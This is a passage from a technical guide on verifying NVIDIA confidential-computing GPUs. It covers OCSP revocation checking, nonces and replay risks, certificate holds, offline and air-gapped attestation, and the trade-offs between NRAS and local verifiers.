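The outsider can also avoid both the guest's verifier and NRAS by sending the guest a nonce and checking the raw evidence with its own copy of `nvattest`, so it knows which verifier ran and where the verdict came from. It still needs collateral from NVIDIA and a CPU quote that covers the driver.

The new risk is to the verifier itself, which has to parse binary reports, certificates and XML files from an untrusted machine, where an attacker may have written them. A bug in the parsing code could let the attacker take over the verifier, which may also hold the keys the outsider wants to protect. An outsider that accepts several types of CPU and GPU needs parsing code for each.

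Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMee*, propose a way to reduce that risk. In their design, the machine under examination names or supplies the program for checking its own evidence. This sounds like letting a suspect choose the judge, but the outsider can see which program it was and reject it:

1. The attesting machine sends its evidence with an identifier for a verification program, or with the program itself.
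2. The outsider's verifier hashes the program and checks its signature, if it has one.
3. The verifier runs the program in a WebAssembly sandbox, an isolated environment that limits its computing time and its access to files. Programs from unknown signers have no network access.
4. The verifier adds the program's hash and the signer's public key to its own signed result.
5. A policy accepts the result only if it authorises that program, or that signer, for that type of evidence.

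The verifier must choose the policy without consulting the program's output. Otherwise, a malicious program could label its evidence as an Intel quote and make the verifier apply the rules for Intel quotes.

The team built this into Trustee and timed each check over 50 runs. The sandboxed check of AMD SEV-SNP evidence took 3.67 times as long as the ordinary one, or 1.47 times as long (less than 3 ms longer) when the sandbox could call the host's cryptography. The sandboxed Intel TDX check was 3.3% faster than Trustee's own, but only because the team had switched to a faster library. With the same library on both sides, it was 3.17 times slower. These delays would hardly matter to a customer who attests a GPU before loading a model.

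The sandbox protects the outsider's machine but does not ensure that the verdict is correct. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues acknowledge that an authorised program with a logic error can still produce wrong claims, and they leave open how an outsider decides which signers to trust. They built programs for AMD SEV-SNP, Intel's TDX and older SGX, and two kinds of software evidence, but none for NVIDIA's evidence. A GPU version would let an outsider see which code had checked the GPU, but would not reveal an altered driver.

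### Is NRAS the "Most Secure" option?

NVIDIA labels the NRAS route "Most Secure" in its documentation. NVIDIA's *Integration Options* rates remote attestation "Highest" for security, and rates local attestation and Trust Outpost, NVIDIA's customer-managed product, "High". It lists the benefits of remote attestation as NVIDIA-managed infrastructure, automatic updates and audit trails. Automatic updates improve security, because many customers would otherwise run old verifiers, but the other two benefits mostly save work.

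An outsider depends on different things in each arrangement:

| | Check in the guest | Check by NRAS | Check by the outsider's verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier's code | Code in the guest, which the CPU quote must cover | NVIDIA's service | The outsider's own copy |
| Kernel driver | Must be honest | Must be honest | Must be honest |
| Collateral | NVIDIA's, through the guest | NVIDIA's, inside its service | NVIDIA's, fetched by the outsider |
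| Protection of the verdict | A signing key tied to the CPU quote | NVIDIA's signature | The verdict never leaves the outsider's machine |

The label is fair for an outsider who would otherwise accept an unsigned result from a guest whose software they cannot identify, because NRAS is much better than that. NRAS has less of an advantage if a CPU quote covers the guest's verifier and driver, because the outsider then has good reason to believe the local result too. A guest that checks the GPU for its own use gains little from NRAS, since software in the same guest has to read the NRAS token and act on it.

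The label is hardest to justify when outsiders run their own verifier. If they keep the software up to date, this requires no more trust than NRAS, because it relies on NVIDIA's certificates and RIMs but not on NVIDIA's verdict. The ranking also leaves out the driver, which matters more than the choice of verifier. An in-guest check backed by a CPU quote that covers the driver protects an outsider better than an NRAS token without such a quote.

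## How does a verifier learn that a GPU, driver or firmware version has been revoked?

The checks on signatures, nonces and measurements cannot detect a stolen key or a driver version with a known flaw. A thief who copies the device identity key out of an H100 can certify their own attestation key and sign reports that pass all these checks.

Both problems have rough precedents. According to Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware*, malware authors obtained a certificate that NVIDIA used to sign its software. In *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a company asks for the minimum driver version its servers need to fix a memory-safety flaw, rated 8.8 out of 10, from a May 2026 bulletin. A verifier could not determine that version from the signature on an older version's RIM.

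The issuer of a certificate can revoke it, or withdraw it before it expires. This is necessary because a device certificate may not expire for thousands of years. The verifier learns of a revocation by using OCSP (Online Certificate Status Protocol) to ask a server, called the responder, about each certificate.

### What NVIDIA can withdraw

NVIDIA has run its OCSP service for general use since July 2023. It covers the H100's device certificates and the certificates in driver and VBIOS RIMs, so NVIDIA can revoke a single GPU or a whole driver or VBIOS version.

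| Certificate chain | What a revocation withdraws | What NVIDIA tells the user to do |
|---|---|---|
| Device | One GPU | Stop using the device and get a replacement |
| Driver RIM | One driver version, on every GPU | Switch to a version that NVIDIA has not revoked |
| VBIOS RIM | One VBIOS version, on every GPU | Switch to a version that NVIDIA has not revoked |

A customer can usually install a different driver in the guest, but only the machine's owner can be expected to update the VBIOS. NVIDIA could also revoke a certificate higher up the device chain, such as a provisioner's, which would revoke every GPU whose certificate chains up to it.

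A stolen attestation key is harder to deal with than a stolen identity key. The GPU issues the attestation certificate itself, so NVIDIA presumably has no record of it to revoke. Revoking the RIM of the flawed driver may not stop the thief, because a forged report can include a newer driver version and its published hashes, and none of the documented steps compares the firmware identity with the RIM. Revoking the GPU's identity certificate would stop the thief, but it would also end attested use of that GPU, even if the owner has since installed the fix.

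### One request and its answer

NVIDIA's *API Documentation* prints a complete exchange from September 2024, made with the openssl command-line tool. The request identifies the certificate by three values: a hash of the issuer's name, a hash of the issuer's public key, and the certificate's serial number, 860BEA704EB340D4. The main fields of the response are these:

| Field | Value in the example | Meaning |
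|---|---|---|
| Certificate status | good | The responder's answer |
| Produced at | 11 September 2024, 05:56:09 GMT | When the responder signed the answer |
| This update | 11 September 2024, 05:56:09 GMT | When the responder knew the status to be correct |
| Next update | 12 September 2024, 05:56:09 GMT | When newer information will be available at the latest |
| Signature algorithm | ECDSA with SHA-384 | How the responder signed the answer |

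The answer is therefore valid for exactly 24 hours. NVIDIA describes the service as a check on device identity certificates, but this example concerns a RIM. The issuer's key hash in the request matches that of the authority "NVIDIA Reference Value L3 GH100 002". GH100 is the H100's chip.

A verifier should not rely on the word "good" until it has checked the answer itself:

1. The responder's signature on the answer is valid.
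2. The authority that issued the certificate in question also issued the responder's certificate, and marked it for signing OCSP answers.
3. The answer concerns the certificate that the verifier asked about.
4. The answer contains the verifier's nonce, if it sent one.
5. The current time falls between "this update" and "next update".

The sample command includes `-noverify`, which makes openssl skip the signature check, and `-no_nonce`, which leaves out the nonce. That is fine for a demonstration, but a startup script that used the same command would accept a "good" response from anyone, including the host.

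The responder's own certificate was valid from 31 October 2023 to 31 October 2026. Its "OCSP No Check" extension means verifiers should not check whether it has been revoked, since that check would require another signed response, whose signer would need checking in turn. As a result, someone who stole the responder's key could sign "good" responses for any certificate from the same authority until the responder's certificate expired.

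### Good, revoked and unknown

Oracle's *Online Certificate Status Protocol* explains that a "good" status means, at a minimum, only that nobody has revoked the certificate. That status does not establish that the authority ever issued the certificate or that it is still within its validity dates, so the verifier still has to validate the chain.

"Revoked" means the issuer has withdrawn the certificate, permanently or temporarily. "Unknown" means the responder cannot answer, for example because it does not recognise the issuer or has no revocation data for it, according to the software company Nexus.

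NVIDIA's current verifier, NVAT, accepts only an OCSP status of "good". NVIDIA's *Evidence Policy* also lists a matching nonce among the default rules. NVIDIA lists separate NRAS error codes for failure to reach the OCSP service (5001), a revoked certificate (5002) and an unknown one (5003). NRAS errors come with an empty claim, yet version 3.0 of the claims has fields for each chain's status and revocation reason. A relying party should handle both error codes and status fields, and treat a missing claim as a failure.

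The revocation reason is a code from a standard list. Red Hat's *Chapter 6. Revoking certificates and issuing CRLs* gives code 1 for a compromised private key, which would fit a GPU whose identity key had leaked. Code 4 means another certificate has replaced this one, and code 6 means the certificate is on hold. The common codes concern keys, owners and issuers, so a driver with a security flaw would have to go under a code that fits only loosely.

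### Certificates on hold

A hold is a revocation that the issuer can lift. Red Hat says that software should treat a certificate on hold as revoked. NVIDIA puts a RIM's certificate on hold to mark the driver or firmware as early-access software, so a hold on a RIM does not mean that anyone has found a flaw.

By default, the in-guest verifier refuses software whose RIM certificate is on hold. NVIDIA's *Usage*, the manual page for the Python verifier, describes the option `--allow_hold_cert`, which lets attestation continue despite the hold. The option applies to certificates in RIM files, so a GPU whose own certificate was on hold should still fail. NVIDIA made the setting configurable in its Attestation SDK on 6 December 2024 and released a correction three days later, because the SDK had not set it properly. NVAT has an equivalent function.

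NVIDIA does not state whether NRAS's overall result is true or false when the revocation reason is a hold. It does list a claim called `x-nvidia-attestation-warning`, which both NRAS and the SDKs fill in when that happens. A relying party that wants to exclude early-access software should therefore require the status "good" for all three chains in its own policy. NVIDIA's sample policy has no such rule and would not catch a hold.

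Before installing a version, customers can also look it up in NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, which lists supported combinations of GPU, VBIOS, driver and confidential-computing mode, along with the status of the RIM. For entries marked "CERTHOLD", it refers readers to the verifier's documentation. The matrix is only a planning guide, because the verifier relies on the OCSP response.

### What the OCSP nonce does

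The nonce in an OCSP request shows that the revocation service answered recently, just as the separate nonce in the GPU's attestation report shows that the GPU did.

The host can replay an old answer to a revocation check unless the guest sends a random number with its request and requires the signed answer to contain it. For example, the host could save a "good" answer on Monday morning and give it to the guest that afternoon, after NVIDIA revoked the certificate at noon. Without the random number, the guest would accept the saved answer because NVIDIA signed it and it has not expired.

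The guest has to require a nonce in the response, because the standard for OCSP nonces, published by the RFC Editor, allows a responder to leave it out even when the request contains one. An attacker on the network can therefore replay an earlier response that never had a nonce. A verifier that treated the nonce as optional would accept that response, but NVAT requires a matching nonce by default, which should exclude it.

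NVIDIA nevertheless lets customers turn the nonce off. It added the option to nvTrust in February 2025, and the code change for that release, *Release/v2.3.0*, keeps the nonce on unless the caller disables it. The option works only for local attestation, and NVIDIA offers it for high-performance uses that rely on cached OCSP responses.

Without a nonce, a responder can sign an answer in advance and serve the same copy to a thousand guests. A nonce makes every answer unique, so the responder must sign each one on request. Large certificate systems have long had this problem, and *The Lightweight Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) Profile for High-Volume Environments* (Ito, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) defines a version of OCSP that reduces traffic and the work the client has to do.

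NVIDIA strongly recommends HTTPS when the nonce is off, and says that it can partly reduce the risk of replay. HTTPS stops the host from inserting an old answer between the guest and the server, but it doesn't help if the server is a cache that holds an old answer.

### How long can a revocation go unnoticed?

Let V be the time for which an OCSP answer is valid, and let G be a grace period during which the verifier still accepts an answer that has expired. Without a nonce, a verifier can miss a revocation for up to

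longest delay = V + G

In NVIDIA's example, V is 24 hours. An operator might choose a 72-hour grace period to cover a long weekend. If the responder signs a "good" response at 09:00 on Monday and NVIDIA revokes the certificate a minute later, the response expires at 09:00 on Tuesday and the grace period ends at 09:00 on Friday. The revoked GPU or driver can therefore pass verification for almost 96 hours.

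A hostile host can bring about this case every time by requesting a new answer every few minutes, keeping the latest, and replaying it once NVIDIA revokes the certificate. The host can then use that answer for nearly its full validity period, whereas a revocation at a random moment would on average fall halfway through it.

If the guest checks its GPU every R hours, a workload that starts just before the delay ends continues until the next check, so the total delay becomes V + G + R.

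| Settings | Longest time a workload can use a revoked GPU or driver |
|---|---|
| Nonce on, check every 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Nonce off, V = 24, no grace, check every 24 hours | 48 hours |
| Nonce off, V = 24, G = 72, check every 24 hours | 120 hours |
| Nonce off, V = 24, G = 72, check every 7 days | 264 hours (11 days) |

The figures assume that NVIDIA's responder reflects a revocation immediately and that the guest's clock is right. The second assumption is weaker. If the host sets the guest's clock back, an expired answer looks current and V no longer limits anything. The nonce does not depend on the clock, which is a good reason to leave it on where the network allows.

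NVIDIA's *OCSP Client* describes a cache for NVAT that stores each answer for a chosen time or until its next update, whichever is shorter. The cache has no grace period, so G = 0. A shorter storage time reduces the delay if the network is honest, but does much less against a hostile host, which can replay an old answer to each new request until that answer expires.

### If no answer comes

The host carries the guest's network traffic, so it can block the OCSP request. The verifier can then refuse the GPU (failing closed) or accept it with a note in the log (failing open).

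Failing open would make the check useless against the host, which is the attacker in this threat model, because a host that knows its GPU's certificate has been revoked would drop the check's packets. Failing closed lets the host stop the workload, but it can already do that in many other ways.

The argument for failing open is that if an honest fault takes down NVIDIA's service, every customer that fails closed loses the ability to start new workloads at about the same time. Changes to the service can have a similar effect. In August 2025 NVIDIA changed how clients present their access key to the OCSP service. The change was incompatible with earlier clients, so nvTrust users needed version 2.6.2 or later.

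NVIDIA's defaults and Intel Trust Authority both fail closed, but software can still fail open by accident. In the Python SDK, if a program had set up no verifier, the function that collects evidence logged "Unknown verifier - Assuming all is good" and returned an empty list. A startup script should stop on any result other than an explicit pass.

A grace period is a limited form of failing open. The verifier should count it from the expiry of the last good answer. If it counted from the first failed request, the host could restart the guest every few days and begin the period again. The verifier should apply the grace period only when it gets no answer, never when the answer is "revoked".

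NVIDIA's public status page shows whether NRAS, the RIM service and the OCSP service are working. If they are but the guest cannot reach them, the fault is somewhere on the path between them, which includes the host. The operator should open the page from another machine, since the host could show the guest a false copy.

A later check can also fail while the GPU is in use. The guest could then set the ready state back to 0, but NVIDIA warns that the driver will then fail to load until the whole VM is reset. That is reasonable if the GPU has been revoked, but drastic if the check only failed to get an answer, in which case the guest could first stop sending new data and retry.

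### Revocation in the guest and at NRAS

An in-guest verifier sends its OCSP requests through the host's network, but NRAS does not, so the host cannot choose which OCSP answer NRAS receives. The host can only block the guest's connection to NRAS, which leaves the guest without a token. NRAS therefore protects better against replayed answers than an in-guest verifier with the nonce turned off, but the difference is small when the nonce is on.

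The two arrangements also differ in who sets the rules:

| | Check in the guest | Check by NRAS |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks the OCSP service | The guest | NRAS |
| Who decides on nonces, holds and grace periods | Whoever configures the guest | NVIDIA |
| What a relying party can add | Its own rules on the claims, if it receives them | Its own rules on the claims |
| What outlives a revocation | The guest's last verdict, until the next check | The token, until it expires |

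Intel has tried both approaches with SGX, its older technology for protected programs. At first, every relying party had to use the Intel Attestation Service, so the same grace period applied to all. Some software vendors wanted a longer one, some a shorter one and some none, and Intel settled on a default that satisfied most. Later, relying parties could verify the evidence with a library, which can apply a different grace period for each of them and can even accept expired collateral.

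NRAS resembles the first scheme. A relying party can be stricter than NVIDIA by refusing a token whose claims show a hold, but it cannot be more lenient, because an error leaves it with no claims to evaluate. The in-guest verifier resembles the second scheme. Its flexibility can be a weakness for an outsider, because whoever controls the guest can turn off the nonce or allow holds. The Python SDK reads the hold setting from an environment variable, `NV_ALLOW_HOLD_CERT`, which is false by default according to the package description that Socket reproduces. Version 3.0 of the claims includes the nonce result and revocation reason for each chain, so an outsider can detect these settings if the CPU quote gives it grounds to trust the verifier that wrote the claims.

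Neither in-guest verification nor NRAS withdraws a verdict after issuing it. If NRAS issues a token one minute before NVIDIA revokes the GPU's certificate, the token's signature stays valid until the token expires. A five-minute token lifetime, like the one in Intel's sample, limits the delay in detecting the revocation to five minutes. For a relying party that accepts day-old tokens, the delay can be 24 hours, even though NRAS checked the revocation status at the right time. For a long-running workload, only a new check with a new nonce will reveal the revocation.

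### Has NVIDIA revoked anything?

There appears to be no published case of NVIDIA revoking an H100's certificate, or permanently revoking the RIM of a driver or VBIOS version. The compatibility matrix includes a "CERTHOLD" status, which suggests that NVIDIA does use holds. When repaired memory channels made some driver versions fail attestation, NVIDIA advised customers to upgrade and did not mention revoking the older versions. But those versions were not a security risk, so this is weak evidence of what NVIDIA would do about a dangerous one.

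Revocations could also have happened without any announcement. An OCSP responder returns the status of one certificate at a time and does not publish a list. An outsider could still find revoked software versions by downloading every RIM from NVIDIA's RIM service and checking the status of the certificates in each. Nobody outside NVIDIA can do the same for GPUs, because the requests need the serial number of every GPU's certificate.

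A relying party should therefore not assume that NVIDIA revokes a driver version as soon as it publishes a security bulletin. It can read the bulletins itself and raise the minimum driver and VBIOS versions in its own policy. The new minimums apply from the next check, whatever the OCSP service returns.

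## Can a GPU be verified without a network connection?

In 2025, a developer set up an Intel TDX machine with an H200, a GPU of the same generation as the H100, at a site with no outside network connection. Attestation with NVIDIA's local verifier failed because the request to the revocation service timed out. The verifier also relied on NVIDIA's RIM service, which the machine could not reach either. The developer asked whether there was any way to attest offline.

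A GPU can be partly verified offline. A site can copy in most of what the verifier needs beforehand, and the GPU and the guest produce the rest during verification. However, a disconnected verifier cannot determine whether NVIDIA has revoked a certificate since the site last updated those materials.

### What keeps and what goes stale

The GPU signs its report inside the machine, and the nonce in that report is a random number that anyone on the site can generate. Neither needs a network. The other inputs differ in how long a copy remains useful:

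| Input | How long a copy keeps | Can a site import it in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's root certificates | Years | Yes, with the verifier software |
| Driver RIM and VBIOS RIM | Until the certificates in the file expire | Yes, one file for each version |
| OCSP answer without a nonce | 24 hours in NVIDIA's example | Yes, but a day's supply at most |
| OCSP answer with a nonce | One request | No |

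The root certificates are the easiest part to supply offline, because NVIDIA ships a root certificate file with its Python verifier. NVIDIA tells users to reinstall the software if the file is missing.

A site that runs two driver versions and three VBIOS versions needs five RIMs, because the same driver RIM serves GPUs with different VBIOS versions. VBIOS identifiers also contain numbers that appear to describe the board, so two board models may need separate VBIOS RIMs. An operator can download each file on a connected machine with curl and an API key. The operator can then check for copying errors with the SHA-256 hash that the RIM service returns with each file, but detecting forgery requires checking NVIDIA's signature inside the file.

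Revocation answers are the difficult part, because nobody can obtain in advance an answer containing a nonce that the verifier has yet to choose.

An offline site can use answers fetched elsewhere if they contain no nonce, but it needs many of them. Each GPU has its own device identity certificate, so a site with 64 GPUs needs at least 64 new answers a day, plus answers for the RIM certificates and for the certificate authorities above the GPUs.

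AMD's CPU attestation uses a certificate revocation list (CRL), a single signed file that names every revoked certificate from one authority. A site can copy in one such file for all its servers. The IETF wiki reproduces the certificate that signs reference values for NVIDIA's ConnectX-7 network adapter. That certificate includes addresses for both a CRL and an OCSP server, so NVIDIA has at least some CRLs. However, the components that NVIDIA documents for its Attestation SDK (NVAT) read only OCSP responses.

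### What NVAT supports

For a local verifier in NVAT, the programmer supplies a source of RIMs and an OCSP client. NVIDIA's *RIM Store* documents three sources: NVIDIA's online service, a directory on the local disk, and an in-memory cache in front of either. The directory lets the verifier get RIMs without a network connection. The cache is not enough on its own because it is empty after every restart.

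For OCSP, NVIDIA documents a client that queries a web address and a cache that wraps another client, but neither reads saved answers from a file. A disconnected site therefore has to run its own small server that returns imported answers, and point NVAT at it. The site also has to turn off the nonce check in NVAT's evidence policy, because saved answers cannot contain the right nonce.

The `nvattest` command has fewer options than the library. NVIDIA lists command options for changing the RIM and OCSP addresses, but none for reading RIMs from a directory or turning off the nonce. To use saved revocation responses, a site must therefore write a program that calls the library.

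NVIDIA also does not document a setting for accepting an expired answer. Its page on evidence policy covers the claims version, certificates on hold and the nonce, but not a grace period. If a courier brings answers once a week, and each lasts a day, the site has no current answer for six days out of seven. Setting the verifier's clock back to the day of the last delivery would disable the expiry check on the answer, but also every other expiry check, including those on the RIM certificates.

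The sample code can also mislead programmers. NVIDIA's *Configuration Guide* for Rust programmers who use NVAT ends with a complete example that creates a RIM store on the local disk and an OCSP client for NVIDIA's online service. The example then runs attestation without passing either one to the object that does the checking. Both variable names begin with an underscore, the Rust convention for an unused value. A programmer who copies the example may believe that the verifier is reading the local files, and find out otherwise only after disconnecting the network.

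The names of the environment variables that redirect the verifier also vary. The variable for the RIM service's address is `NVAT_RIM_SERVICE_BASE_URL` on the older library page and `NVAT_RIM_STORE_BASE_URL` in the newer guide, and the OCSP variable's name changes too. If an operator sets a name that the installed release does not recognise, the verifier will probably try NVIDIA's public address and time out. With the sample guide's settings of five retries and a ten-second limit on each connection, one such request could take a minute to fail.

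A site that writes its own OCSP check with OpenSSL, a cryptography library, should check which value the nonce comparison returns, not just whether it is true. According to OpenSSL's *OCSP_request_add1_nonce*, the comparison function returns 1 if the nonces match, 2 if neither message has one, 3 if only the answer has one, 0 if they differ and −1 if only the request has one. C treats any nonzero number as true, so a program that tests only for "true" would accept −1, which is the result when the verifier asks for a nonce and receives a saved answer.

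### Restricted networks

Many sites that describe themselves as air-gapped block general internet access but allow a few approved connections. NVAT can send its requests through an HTTP proxy, a server that forwards web traffic, so a firewall can allow the proxy to reach only NVIDIA's RIM and OCSP services. The verifier then gets a live OCSP answer with its own nonce, so revocation checking works as it does on an open network and the site does not need to store old answers.

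NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* provides for this case. The template is a form for recording how an organisation has set up confidential computing on Kubernetes, a system for running packaged applications across many machines. Its network row allows outbound connections to the key-release server, the application image store, and NVIDIA's collateral service "or local cache". Where policy permits a direct connection to the collateral service, the service is better than the cache because its answers are current.

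### Trust Outpost

For organisations that prefer a cache, NVIDIA offers Trust Outpost, software that runs on the customer's premises and stores RIM and OCSP data. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* calls it ideal for air-gapped systems and for organisations with strict rules on where data may go. Access requires an agreement with NVIDIA.

Trust Outpost is "air-gapped" only in a loose sense. According to NVIDIA's *Trust Outpost (Optional)*, customers with an attestation subscription download a container image (a packaged application), a chart for installing it on Kubernetes, and the source code. They then configure Trust Outpost with a service account key, which it uses to authenticate to NVIDIA's attestation services. The machine that runs Trust Outpost therefore needs a connection to NVIDIA, at least while the software refreshes, though the GPU servers can be isolated.

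NVIDIA's public pages do not describe how to refresh Trust Outpost's data from a disk or USB drive, and leave configuration details to a deployment guide in the subscribers' catalogue. A fully disconnected site should confirm with NVIDIA whether this is possible before signing an agreement. If it is not, the site could run Trust Outpost on a connected machine and build its own way of carrying the data across.

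NVIDIA's licence defines Trust Outpost only as a caching solution for RIM and OCSP data, so the guest or a server on the site still has to check the evidence. Unless Trust Outpost sends NVIDIA a new query for each request, its OCSP responses cannot contain the verifier's nonce, and the verifier must accept responses without one.

### What the licence requires of a cache

The licence terms for confidential computing, which NVIDIA (2026) last modified on 4 September, put conditions on customers who cache the output of NVIDIA's services while providing a product to end users. Such a customer must:

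- publish documentation stating how often it caches the data, and that NVIDIA may update the data more often;
- include a prominent link to NVIDIA's own documentation;
- tell end users promptly when NVIDIA revokes any of the output, with instructions for fixing the problem;
- leave the output unaltered if it presents it as NVIDIA's, and describe its source and content accurately.

The terms set no refresh interval. A cloud company that refreshed its cache once a month, and published that fact, would apparently meet the first condition. It would be less likely to meet the third, because it could learn of a revocation four weeks late. The terms do not define "promptly", so a customer choosing a provider should ask how many hours pass between refreshes.

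The same terms forbid a provider from directly or indirectly stopping its end users from using NVIDIA's services themselves. A provider that offers confidential GPUs on a network with no outside access would need to ask NVIDIA how this clause applies. An organisation that caches data only for its own staff has no end users as the terms use the phrase, so the caching duties do not apply to it, though the published interval would be just as useful to its security team.

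### Who should control the cache?

An H100 user has asked NVIDIA to document a supported offline procedure, including how often to refresh cached revocation data and RIMs, when to discard them, and who should control the cache to prevent attacks that use out-of-date data. The user said even a sample caching proxy would help. Trust Outpost meets the request for a proxy, but only for customers who have an agreement. NVIDIA's public guides still don't recommend how often to refresh the cached data or when to discard it. The closest thing to official guidance is the 24-hour validity of the sample OCSP response.

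Whoever runs the cache can hide a revocation by replaying an old "good" answer. The threat model treats the host's operator as an adversary, so the relying party, or someone it trusts who does not also run the host, should run the cache.

NVIDIA's configuration template assigns the network row, including the cache, to the "Platform operator and security team". This makes sense if the platform operator and the data's owner are the same organisation. In a rented cloud, the platform operator is the party that confidential computing is meant to exclude, so only the customer's security team should run the cache.

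NVIDIA argues that its RIM service is safer than local copies because it keeps reference values away from environments that an attacker may have compromised. This adds little protection against tampering, since altering a local copy breaks its signature. The service has a stronger advantage in freshness, because it can stop supplying a file at once, while a local copy remains until someone deletes it.

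### A procedure for a disconnected site

NVIDIA doesn't publish a complete procedure for offline verification, but a site can assemble one from NVIDIA's documented tools and its own small OCSP server. In this setup, the data owner's security team runs the imports and a verification server inside the site, and the GPU host administrators have no access to either.

1. Inside the site, the team runs `nvattest collect-evidence` in a guest on each machine. It records the driver and VBIOS versions and takes copies of the GPUs' certificate chains out of the site.
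2. On a connected machine, the team downloads the RIMs for those versions and requests an OCSP answer for every certificate that NVIDIA issued, without a nonce.
3. It checks NVIDIA's signatures, reads the latest security bulletins, and updates the minimum driver and VBIOS versions in its policy.
4. It packs the files into a bundle with a date and a sequence number, and signs the bundle with the team's own key.
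5. A courier carries the bundle in. The verification server checks the team's signature and refuses any bundle whose sequence number is not higher than the last.
6. When a guest starts, the verification server sends it a nonce, receives the CPU quote and the GPU evidence, checks both against the imported files, and releases the data key if they pass.

NVIDIA's signatures prove who made each file, but not that the bundle is complete or up to date. The team's signature and sequence number prevent someone from delivering an old bundle again.

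Besides the GPU files, the site also has to check the CPU quote. Anjuna's *Verifying AMD SEV-SNP attestation in an air-gapped environment* describes a similar process for this check, using the company's confidential-computing software. The administrator generates a file on the isolated server that identifies the certificates it needs, fetches them from AMD on a connected machine, and copies them back. The revocation list goes to the server that verifies the reports, because that server checks revocation during verification. After that, the server needs no access to AMD. On an Intel TDX site, the signed baselines for the CPU's firmware last about a month, so they also need regular delivery.

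| What the site imports | When | What authenticates it |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's root certificates | With each new version of the verifier | Comparison with a copy from a second source |
| Driver and VBIOS RIMs | Before installing a new driver or VBIOS | NVIDIA's signature |
| OCSP answers for GPUs and RIMs | Daily, if the site can manage it | NVIDIA's signature |
| AMD's certificates | When the site adds a server or updates CPU firmware | AMD's signature |
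| AMD's revocation list | Before the current list expires | AMD's signature |
| Minimum versions and other policy | With every bundle | The team's signature |

If a site cannot manage a daily courier, the team can carry the saved evidence to a connected machine and run `nvattest attest` on the file there, with the nonce that belongs to it. This is simpler and needs no special settings. The OCSP check is then live and uses its own nonce. Doing this weekly would reveal a revoked GPU or RIM within about a week, and the team could then remove that GPU or driver version from its approved list. It would not show the GPU's present state, because the report dates from before the journey, so each guest still needs a check at startup. The team could also submit the file to NRAS, but the token would arrive back on site too late to control that startup.

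### Which clock decides what has expired?

A verifier needs the date to judge whether a RIM certificate or an OCSP response has expired. A connected computer can correct its clock from a time server on the internet. A guest on a disconnected site has only the time its host provides, so the host can start it with a false date.

Setting the date back is useful to an attacker because an OCSP response from before a revocation then looks current. Setting it forward makes everything look expired and stops the guest, which the host could do more simply by switching the guest off.

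The signed dates in a guest's files give it a lower limit on the current date. If the newest OCSP answer was signed on 12 March, a clock showing 9 March must be wrong. This check fails if the host sets the clock back and also withholds the newer files, because the false date is then consistent with the old files. A guest that starts from a read-only image with no memory of earlier runs has nothing else to compare them with. A tamper-proof counter does not solve the problem by itself, because it measures the time since the guest started and the guest still needs a starting date.

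Two arrangements avoid relying on the host:

- A verification server on the site, run by the relying party, checks the evidence and judges expiry by its own clock. The host cannot reach that clock. An error of a few seconds a day does not matter when the shortest validity period is 24 hours.
- A time server on the site signs the current date together with a nonce from the guest. The host cannot alter the reply or reuse an old one, but it can delay it, so the guest knows only that the true time is no earlier than the signed time.

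Running the check on a server outside the guest is simpler, because a site that controls the release of its data keys needs such a server anyway. The guest's clock then no longer affects whether the GPU receives any data. If the check has to run inside the guest, the signed time is worth the extra work, because without it a host that controls both the clock and the cache can hide a revocation indefinitely.

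### Which guarantees survive

Disconnection leaves the cryptographic checks on the GPU intact and affects the ones that depend on recent news from NVIDIA:

| Guarantee | On a disconnected site |
|---|---|
| The GPU has a key that NVIDIA certified | Survives |
| The report answers the current request | Survives, because the attestation nonce is generated on site |
| The firmware matches NVIDIA's published values | Survives, for every version whose RIM the site imported |
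| The certificates have not expired | Survives only if the verifier has a trustworthy clock |
| NVIDIA has not revoked the GPU or the software version | Weakens to the age of the newest OCSP answer |
| The software has no known flaw | Weakens to the age of the newest bulletin the team has read |

An importing team can partly make up for the last two. The minimum versions in the site's own policy work without a network, and the team can also ban an old driver by deleting its RIM from the local store. This works because a verifier restricted to a directory, unlike an online one, fails any version whose file is missing.

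Removing an old RIM from the directory works only if the host cannot put it back, because the file still has a valid NVIDIA signature and the verifier would accept it again. The directory should therefore be on the relying party's verification server or inside a read-only guest image that the CPU quote covers. Using the guest image means building a new one, with new expected measurements, for every driver or VBIOS update.

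A stolen device identity key is harder to handle offline, because the site will learn of the theft only from a revocation. The team can reduce the risk by keeping a list of its own GPUs' identity certificates and rejecting all others. A key stolen from someone else's GPU is then useless against the site, but a theft from one of the team's own GPUs would still go undetected until the next delivery.

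## Which arrangement suits which deployment, and what does it cost?

In the two published measurements, attesting a confidential VM together with its GPU took about one second and about eight seconds. Both are shorter than the time a confidential VM takes to boot. For most customers, the larger drawbacks are depending on NVIDIA's servers, paying for a licence, and sending NVIDIA information about their GPUs.

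### How long a check takes

The faster result comes from EnclaveX, a system that protects an AI application even from the administrators of its Kubernetes cluster, who can normally open a command line inside a confidential VM. EnclaveX therefore gives decryption keys to an application only after the VM and GPU have passed attestation and the application has then passed a separate check. It also disables memory dumps in the guest's kernel.

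In *ENCLAVEX*, Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) timed that attestation on an Intel TDX machine with an H200. It took 1.16 seconds on average over 100 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.03 seconds. The time covers collecting the CPU and GPU evidence, sending it to the verifier (Trustee), checking it and returning the result. The separate check of the application added 0.015 seconds.

The conditions were favourable because Trustee ran on the same host as the confidential VM, so the evidence did not cross a network, and the team had already stored Intel's collateral on that host. The team does not explain how the verifier obtained NVIDIA's collateral.

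The team also skipped verifying the CPU's quote, because the CPU was a pre-production model whose quotes lead to a different Intel root key. They skipped some of the H200's measurements too, because Trustee did not know them. Comparing a few more hashes would take almost no time, so the timing is still useful, but a real deployment should not accept a pass that skips these checks.

In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) measured an average of 8.3 seconds over 100 runs to attest an AMD SEV-SNP machine with an H100. They used NVIDIA's SDK for the GPU and a separate tool for the CPU, but do not report separate times for the two or state whether the SDK checked the evidence locally or sent it to NRAS. In the same system, attesting the AI model took 15.6 seconds and booting a confidential VM took about 18 seconds.

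The sevenfold difference does not show that the H200 or Trustee is faster, because the CPUs, verifiers and network paths all differed and the EnclaveX test omitted some checks.

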